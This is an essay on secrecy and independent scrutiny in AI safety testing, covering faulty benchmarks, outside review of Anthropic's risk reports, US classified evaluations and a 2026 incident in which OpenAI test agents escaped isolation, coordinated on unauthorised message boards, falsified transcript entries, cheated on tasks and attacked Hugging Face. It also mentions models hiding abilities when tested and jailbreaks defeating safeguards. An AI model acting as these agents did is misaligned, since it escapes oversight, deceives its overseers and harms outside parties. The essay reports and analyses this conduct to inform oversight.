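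| Benchmark | Fault | Who reported it | What other people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests rejected correct repairs in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks audited | OpenAI, which had helped select the 500 tasks | All the tasks and tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of tasks were faulty | OpenAI, which had not built it | The tasks that Scale AI has published, but not those it keeps private |
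| FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems | Epoch AI, which runs it | A few sample problems |
| Time horizons | Estimates for recent models were up to 20% too high | METR, which produces them | The results of the runs and the calculation, but not most of the tasks |

The 59.4% applies only to the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed and where faults were most likely. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be others among the tasks it did not audit. Paid programmers had screened all 500 for OpenAI in 2024 and let the faulty ones through.

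A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is. If a test of hacking skill had a similar fault, the developer might conclude that a dangerous model was safe to release. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench tasks in training, which raises scores. With both faults, a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

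In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, METR's error, a 20% overstatement, amounts to about a month of progress. That is too little to change the general picture, though it could matter to a company whose model was close to a limit. METR publishes its data and calculations, so outsiders can reproduce its estimates, but they cannot replicate them on the same tasks.

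Insiders reported three of these four errors, so outsiders are not the only ones who catch mistakes. These cases also don't show that public tests are corrected faster. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which was public, came 18 months after the test's release, and Epoch's correction to FrontierMath, which was almost entirely private, came after about 19 months.

Outsiders could check SWE-bench because its tasks were public. Researchers at York University in Toronto reported in 2024 that some descriptions in the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI had drawn its 500 tasks, gave away the solution. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's audit can read the tasks and disagree. This matters because OpenAI sells models tested on these benchmarks and has an interest in blaming the test when a model fails. With FrontierMath, independent mathematicians had to wait for Epoch to find the errors and must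 now trust that it found them all, while OpenAI, which had paid for much of the benchmark, could see many of the problems and solutions.

### Training the most capable systems in secret

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that secrecy would do the most damage if a company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task. His AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is about alignment, or whether such a system has the goals its makers intended.

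Kokotajlo guessed that companies already had new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, for fear of a public backlash, competitors and government intervention, while using the system to build better ones. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking its alignment. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They would be reluctant to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak information.

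Outsiders can often find ordinary faults after release. Kokotajlo was more worried about an AI system that conceals its faults and resists correction. If the small group missed such a problem before giving the system wide powers, there might be no second chance to fix it. He thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned system that the people in charge believed to be aligned.

Kokotajlo proposed that companies report the abilities of their internal systems and publish a safety case, a document explaining why they think the public is not in danger. Employees could criticise the safety case openly without permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company used internally, but nobody outside would receive the weights. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking, though he said he was less sure of his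 specific proposals than of the problem.

The argument is strongest on the number and independence of the critics. Woodruff's colleagues at Livermore were good physicists, but the laboratory still sent overconfident accounts of its laser to Washington. The argument is weaker on whether more critics would find the fault. Kokotajlo himself writes that nobody can yet measure the goals a model has acquired in training. If no method exists, 10,000 people may miss the same fault as thirty, although they would be more likely to invent one that works.

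Critics replied that wider access would help rivals and criminals. In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader argued that published results would show competitors which research to pursue and help them raise money. Competitors could also copy some of the system's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its answers. Kokotajlo had already addressed part of this, saying he thought China would learn most of it by spying anyway and that Stalin had known more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The reader answered that American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union did. A second commenter thought it mattered more whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety, but neither commenter had evidence on that.

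The same reader asked about misuse, since even then AI companies were not giving academics versions of their models without safeguards. The second commenter replied that companies could monitor a group of 10,000 fairly easily. The first largely accepted this and suggested that AI tools could help people audit about one conversation in a thousand. A random audit at that rate would miss a single dangerous conversation 99.9% of the time, so detection would depend almost entirely on the software that chose which conversations to read. Monitoring is also hardest for the research that benefits most from access, because a researcher testing a model for weapons knowledge asks the same questions as someone who wants a weapon.

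The risk of someone stealing the weights is a stronger reason for secrecy than either of these, because a thief could remove the safeguards and no one could withdraw the copy. That risk justifies restricting access to the weights and to the details of how a company protects them, but it does not justify hiding test results or safety arguments. Kokotajlo's proposal would leave the weights with the company.

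His plan resembles the vetted access that officials failed to arrange for the bird flu papers in 2012. It is more practical in one respect, because a company that lets researchers use a model on its own servers can record what they do and cut them off, whereas nobody could take back an experimental method after sending it to a laboratory. The company still cannot take back dangerous information that the model has already given them. For the most sensitive evidence, companies have instead admitted a few reviewers under confidentiality agreements.

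## 2024 to 2026: outside reviewers admitted to unpublished AI evidence

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can read evidence that a company would never publish, but everyone else gets only the reviewer's opinion. The Skipjack panel examined a secret cipher in much the same way, and JASON read secret studies of plutonium. In 2024 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included outside testing, and a few outsiders have since had this kind of access. The value of their reports depends on how much they saw, how long they had and how much the company could change what they wrote.

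### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into use of the model itself, information about it, and time. With black-box access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets the tester train it further on her own examples. White-box access exposes all the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels, each including the one before.

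| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, for minor updates or low-risk models | Black-box, including versions without safety training or filters | The company's standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in its training, the safeguards and how well they work, brief assertions about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, for a significant jump in ability | Grey-box | A detailed description of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
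| AL3, for a larger jump, when the release decision depends on the result | White-box | A breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of the company's tests | More than 20 business days |

Companies have not always reached even the lowest level. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

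Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access makes testers miss dangers. A tester who fails to get a model to do something dangerous may simply have lacked the means. The released version's safeguards can block her attempts, and with three weeks or less she usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

Even without safeguards, asking a model questions is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. If the model gives a particular dangerous answer 1% of the time, a tester who asks a hundred times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. She can calculate the chance of that answer directly if she can see the probability the model assigns to each word. This works for a short answer whose wording she knows, but much less well for a task with hundreds of steps.

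The argument is convincing for time and safeguards. It is more of an extrapolation for white-box access, because the evidence comes from models that anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues write that no outside evaluator has tried these methods on a company's closed model. They also had to infer current practice from public documents, so some companies may already give more access than they assume.

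Deeper access poses risks for the company. A tester may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and an organisation that tests for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. The simplest protection is to let testers work on site, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

Engineers are also developing ways for a tester and a company to run a test without seeing each other's secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that could run the tester's private questions on the company's private model and release only the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show that a stated calculation gave a stated result without revealing the data behind it, though the proof would not show that the test was good. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and less cumbersome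 before anyone can rely on them for large models.

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries listed secure evaluation infrastructure among their research priorities. They wanted secure access for independent third parties, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Listing this infrastructure as a research priority suggests that nobody has a finished system yet.

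### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it believes the danger from its models is low. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people or organisation using it. METR read drafts with and without the redactions, followed up on the arguments, and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation (METR 2025). Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR found the redactions "justified on balance" by reasons that Anthropic had given publicly. Readers of JASON's plutonium summary had no such outside opinion on the cuts.

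The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again read an unredacted text and published separate reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR's reviewers judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but they wanted more analysis in places.

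In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one section of a broader Anthropic risk report from February. The section argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR noted that its review contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. The reviewers still used unpublished evidence, including what they had seen for the sabotage review, but they tried to mark each place where it influenced their conclusions, so readers can tell which judgements they have to take on trust.

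METR again wrote two reviews, because it expected Anthropic to change the public text. METR (2026) recommended the original review, which assessed the section as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing both was a sensible precaution, because readers could not have learned from the later review alone how good the argument was before the changes.

The reviewers gave real scrutiny to a case that Anthropic had put together itself. A reviewer can notice a weak step in an argument much more easily than the absence of a test the company never ran or a document it never mentioned. Los Alamos exposed Livermore's faulty mirrors by running its own experiments, and reading a risk report cannot replace such experiments.

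### Six days at OpenAI

Investigators had much more raw evidence to examine after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the AI attack on Hugging Face. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research each published this report on their own website. It came from a single outside investigation, although Forlini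 (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described technical reports from two independent firms.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators thought it had, because many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

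The agreement excluded some of the questions the public had most reason to ask. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

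Within those limits, the evidence improved. The investigators at first had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They could learn little from that sample about agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. They described the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI twice invited them back for two more days. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly 1,200 of them from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

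To check whether this set was complete, they then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. Neither an outside reader nor a reviewer who relied on OpenAI's first selection could have made this check.

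Other things remained beyond their reach:

- About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody outside could therefore rerun the model under different conditions to see what had caused the behaviour.
- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign to the contrary, but about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified. The cases they found were small trials, and they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.
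- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They made errors, including missing a large amount of data in an early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

OpenAI also had considerable control over the text. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their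 conclusions except where they note it.

That statement tells readers whether the gaps matter, though they have to trust the people who signed it. The company's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but their unusually frank admission is direct evidence that the need for future access can affect what reviewers write.

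OpenAI brought the critics back twice with more data, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted a whitewash. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims, so their work is not an endorsement of the report.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can disagree

In each of these cases, the company chose whether to have a review. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports, as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, may request an outside review. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so by the time of the August 2026 risk report, and thought it should next time.

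METR depends more on invitations than on payment. It took no fee from OpenAI, and free credits for analysing OpenAI's data give it little incentive to favour the company. Some people have proposed federally funded assessors, who would not need a company's money but would still need a right of access.

Reviewers can disagree with a company in public, as METR did when it published its criticisms of Anthropic's reports. But when a criticism depends on a confidential fact, the company can block the evidence even if it lets the reviewer state the conclusion. Readers then can't easily tell whether the objection is well founded.

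METR got somewhat better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. Each company probably also had less influence over the public report because it covered three competitors.

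The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, after the attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had lacked both kinds of access at OpenAI.

### A proposal for graded disclosure

Four computer scientists at Oxford want an academic conference to set the terms instead of the company. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, set standards for papers that call an advanced model safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. Each paper would list its safety claims, the evidence needed to judge each one, and the model version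 and conditions tested. It would then place each claim in one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, public | Publication would not materially increase the risk of misuse or harm security, privacy or legal interests | Test questions, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes for it, the model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
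| T2, controlled | Publication would create a material risk, but experts can review the evidence in confidence | The evidence to the reviewers, and to the public a summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| T3, restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, the reasons for secrecy, and why neither other tier is possible | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

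The paper uses an invented example to show what readers would get. The example study's claim, based on 2,400 secret questions, is that a model gives little help with weapons of mass destruction. Reviewers examine the questions and accept the claim within its stated scope, but publish three reservations. The software's grades differed from those of most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers, nobody tested the model with the tools an agent would have, and nobody checked whether it had noticed the test. If the 8% held for the full set, about 190 answers would be in dispute. Readers could use that figure without seeing any of the dangerous questions.

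A panel of five to seven people would review most sensitive claims in a secure facility run by a government AI institute or another approved host. Members would serve for three years and stand aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, or had funding ties in the past two. The panel would review at most five papers a year during a trial.

The proposal answers five objections, some more successfully than others. The first objection is that companies cannot release dangerous material. The proposal's answer is good, because companies could show the material to the panel or make a weaker claim. This is hard on a company whose secret evidence is sound, but readers cannot tell that company from one whose evidence is poor.

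Another objection is that safety tests may not predict how a model behaves in everyday use. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that authors would have to state which version and setting they tested. This would stop readers from mistaking a laboratory result for a statement about the product, though it would not make the tests predict everyday behavior more accurately.

Two further objections are that companies do not need NeurIPS to influence governments, and that stricter rules would drive them away from it. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something from a company's refusal to allow even confidential review. I still expect company papers would become rarer under such rules, since developers already make most of their important safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which no conference controls.

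The last objection is that companies could capture the panel or secrets could leak from it. The proposed conflict-of-interest rules help but leave a gap. The main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also allows people from testing organisations if no single developer supplies most of the organisation's funds. Staff of an organisation that got 30% of its money from each of three developers would therefore be eligible.

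The panel would also be short of time. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, or roughly 6 to 12 hours for each member. That is enough to judge whether the evidence supports the wording of a claim, but not to repeat a large test. The panel would publish a joint statement of 200 to 500 words, signed by role and not by name, and the list of required contents does not include dissenting views. The experts who reviewed NIST in 2014 each published a separate assessment, which would be a better model here.

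### European and Californian rules

The law can give someone the right to see evidence without an invitation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, who graded developers' safety frameworks, signatories must give these frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They also send the office a report on each model's risks. The public gets only summaries with sensitive material removed, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

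The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, and treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests. It describes appropriate access only by reference to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three levels of access, but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. A company could therefore argue that black-box access is enough.

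California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow them, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

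European officials can therefore read material that the public cannot and compare companies' reports, but outside scientists may see very little. Californians get a public document that marks what was left out, but no independent expert routinely reads the omitted material. METR read it for Anthropic's reports because Anthropic asked it to. The five-year rule preserves the evidence for a later investigation if it starts before the five years end.

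## 2024 to 2026: US government tests of AI, from public reports to classified benchmarks

METR could read unpublished evidence only because companies invited it, and the US government's testers began in much the same position. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not cover all the leading developers or provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute still published some of its results.

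### Results that anyone could read

The US institute wrote its first reports with the British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In November 2024 the two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December on OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models' skills in biology, hacking and software development before release.

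For part of the hacking test, the Americans gave o1 a set of 40 challenges that anyone could download. It solved 18 of them (45%), and the best of the models they compared it with solved 14 (35%). Readers can see that the difference was four challenges, and they can try the same challenges on another model. The report on Claude included a finding unfavorable to its developer. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, defeated the safeguards tested in most cases.

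Both reports showed how a new model compared with older ones, but the institutes did not judge whether either model was safe to release. The testers had little time, and the reports came out after the companies had released the models.

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That autumn CAISI published its most disputed report, which compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American models. It found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

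Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance. Some developers of open models objected that CAISI had found no back door or spyware but had treated ordinary weaknesses as a national threat. The objection deserved an answer, because the Commerce Department promotes American industry and is not a neutral judge of foreign rivals. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so doubters could repeat much of the work themselves.

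### The nuclear-risk tests

The Energy Department kept its tests secret from the start. In 2024, specialists from its National Nuclear Security Administration began questioning Anthropic's models in a classified setting to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The specialists could hardly have published their questions. Because nuclear weapons information is automatically classified, most of Anthropic's staff could not lawfully have learned which of the models' answers were right.

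The public results were about a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, which it had developed with the agency to flag dangerous nuclear questions. On a set of invented prompts, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The detection rate could be lower in real use, because people with bad intentions may phrase their questions differently. The results also don't show how much the models knew about building a weapon, which the secret tests had examined.

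### The order of June 2026

The government extended secrecy to tests of hacking ability in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model qualified, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

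The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, which may be long before the public gets it. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, and does not require officials to classify or publish the framework.

The order is less clear about the power of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). It directs agencies to "determine the threshold", and provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. On a narrow reading, the director sets the pass mark. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads the order as also giving him the final decision on whether a particular model passes. The difference would matter to a developer who disputed a result, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

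One clause of the order might help outside scientists, because it directs agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". An official could use it to give university researchers the scores, the scoring rule and the number of runs. But the order does not define "researchers", set a deadline or list what an assessment must contain, so an official could also satisfy the clause by briefing a few cleared contractors.

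The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. If the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they are too narrow. Outsiders also cannot look for faulty tasks, which have turned up in several benchmarks that developers relied on.

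### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The article, also published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. A White House spokeswoman praised his work and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

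The claim that CAISI stopped publishing no longer depends on those sources. The Associated Press reported it as fact in November and added that in August members of Congress had started asking why (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The reason is less certain, though security may have been the main one, since the administration worried about models that could carry out cyberattacks. But the Journal's sources also described a struggle over who should test models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and others saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. Officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

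CAISI continued to test models and share results within the government, so the halt did not necessarily make the testing worse, but it removed the part that outsiders could check. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tested, argued for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. The company probably preferred a familiar civilian tester to an unfamiliar one in the security agencies, but it evidently found the public reports tolerable.

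### Senator Warner's claim about Mythos

Results of secret tests can still reach the public through people who have heard about them. On 11 June Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

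Some people on social media took this to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise, in which NSA testers reportedly used Mythos to probe the agency's own networks. Shashank Joshi, whose article in the Economist had spread the quotation, wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out the caveats.

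On 23 June an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, saying the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. A model that finds a flaw may still be unable to use it to break in, because another defense may block the way. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's version.

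The details that a critic would need are almost all missing.

| What the critic needs | What is public about the Mythos test |
|---|---|
| The tasks | No list of systems. "Almost all" might refer to every classified system or, as IBTimes UK puts it, to those that the model was tested against. |
| The number of runs | Nothing |
| The scoring rule | "Broke into" in Warner's account, "found vulnerabilities" in the official's |
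| The tools allowed | Human testers reportedly used the model, but nobody has said what other software they had or what access they started with. |
| The model version | "Mythos", a name that covers more than one version |

The access the testers started with could change what the result means. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the testers probably started somewhere inside. An outside attacker would first have to get in.

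Warner's statement also lacked the kind of comparison that the two institutes had routinely published in 2024. His mention of weeks suggests that people would have taken longer, but no figures for a human team or an older model are public. That June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the result of the exercise may have been due as much to weak government networks as to the model's ability.

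Warner used the general's claim to argue for mandatory testing of new models, but neither his opponents nor his supporters could find out how strong the evidence for it was. He may have repeated the general accurately, and the general may have had excellent evidence.

### A framework that only participants can read

By 1 August the White House had finished the framework that the order called for. Three days later it reviewed the text with companies at a private meeting. Unnamed sources in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that the White House had no plan to publish the framework. The White House declined to comment.

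Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A company can hardly decide whether to follow voluntary rules it hasn't seen. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place. The public knew that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the process because OpenAI's Sam Altman chose to say so, calling it "productive".

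Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to TechRadar, the group asked the court to stop the defendants from withholding unclassified records. The order that Protect Democracy (2026) proposed would have required each defendant to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over everything that was not exempt by the end of the month, with an itemised justification for anything it withheld.

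The White House science office sent 132 pages by 15 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of page after page of grey blocks. Marcus could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

That month the two sides reached an agreement on producing the key documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The fullest account, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's letter and its index of withheld records.

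| Withheld record | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for internal deliberations and privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and privileged advice |
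| 27 emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The index shows that officials were already clearing partners for early access five weeks before the date on the framework. It also shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so it is unlikely to contain many test questions.

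The government's best argument is about the partner lists, which it said it had derived from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. A competitor or a foreign spy would find those customer lists useful. This does not explain why the public cannot read the general rules for taking part. The framework might state the secret threshold, which would justify removing a sentence or a table, but the government maintained that it could not separate out any part for release.

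The national security exemption covers only classified records, so the government has apparently classified the framework, although the order required classification only for the benchmark. The letter warned of "grave damage" to national security, which matches neither the test for Secret nor the one for Top Secret, so the classification level is unclear.

A court may disagree with some of this. Judges generally do not accept internal deliberation as a reason to withhold a policy an agency has adopted and is applying. But the same exemption protects communications with the president, under rules more favorable to the government, and Protect Democracy would still have to overcome the national security claim. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

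### Britain loses access, and perhaps regains it

The restrictions also affected UK AISI, the other government laboratory that had tested American models before release. On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from foreign nationals. Anthropic complied by switching them off for all customers, which also shut out UK AISI. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, UK AISI again did not get access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

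Later that month Politico reported a broader restriction, saying that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* (2026) noted that Politico's sources were an unnamed senior US official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

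The senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to Cairncross's office and quotes de Zoete as saying that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true if American testers had Astra before his institute did.

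On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the institute early. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) but got no immediate response from the White House or either company.

How much such a request harms scientific scrutiny depends on how it works. If British testers merely have to wait their turn, they lose some of their already short testing time. If they never get the model before release, nobody outside the United States can check the American tests in time to influence the release. Having two teams test the same unreleased model separately is about as close to replication as is possible at that stage. The UK institute also has a much larger budget than CAISI, its American counterpart, so it may find things that CAISI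 does not have the staff to look for.

### The American center in November

After an order of 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By November it had no permanent leader, because its director had lost his job in April within days of starting and his replacement had resigned after a few months. Its annual budget of $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's.

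Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. Critics feared that officials would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. The ABC News article gives no example of an altered finding, but such changes would be very hard to detect if the findings were unpublished.

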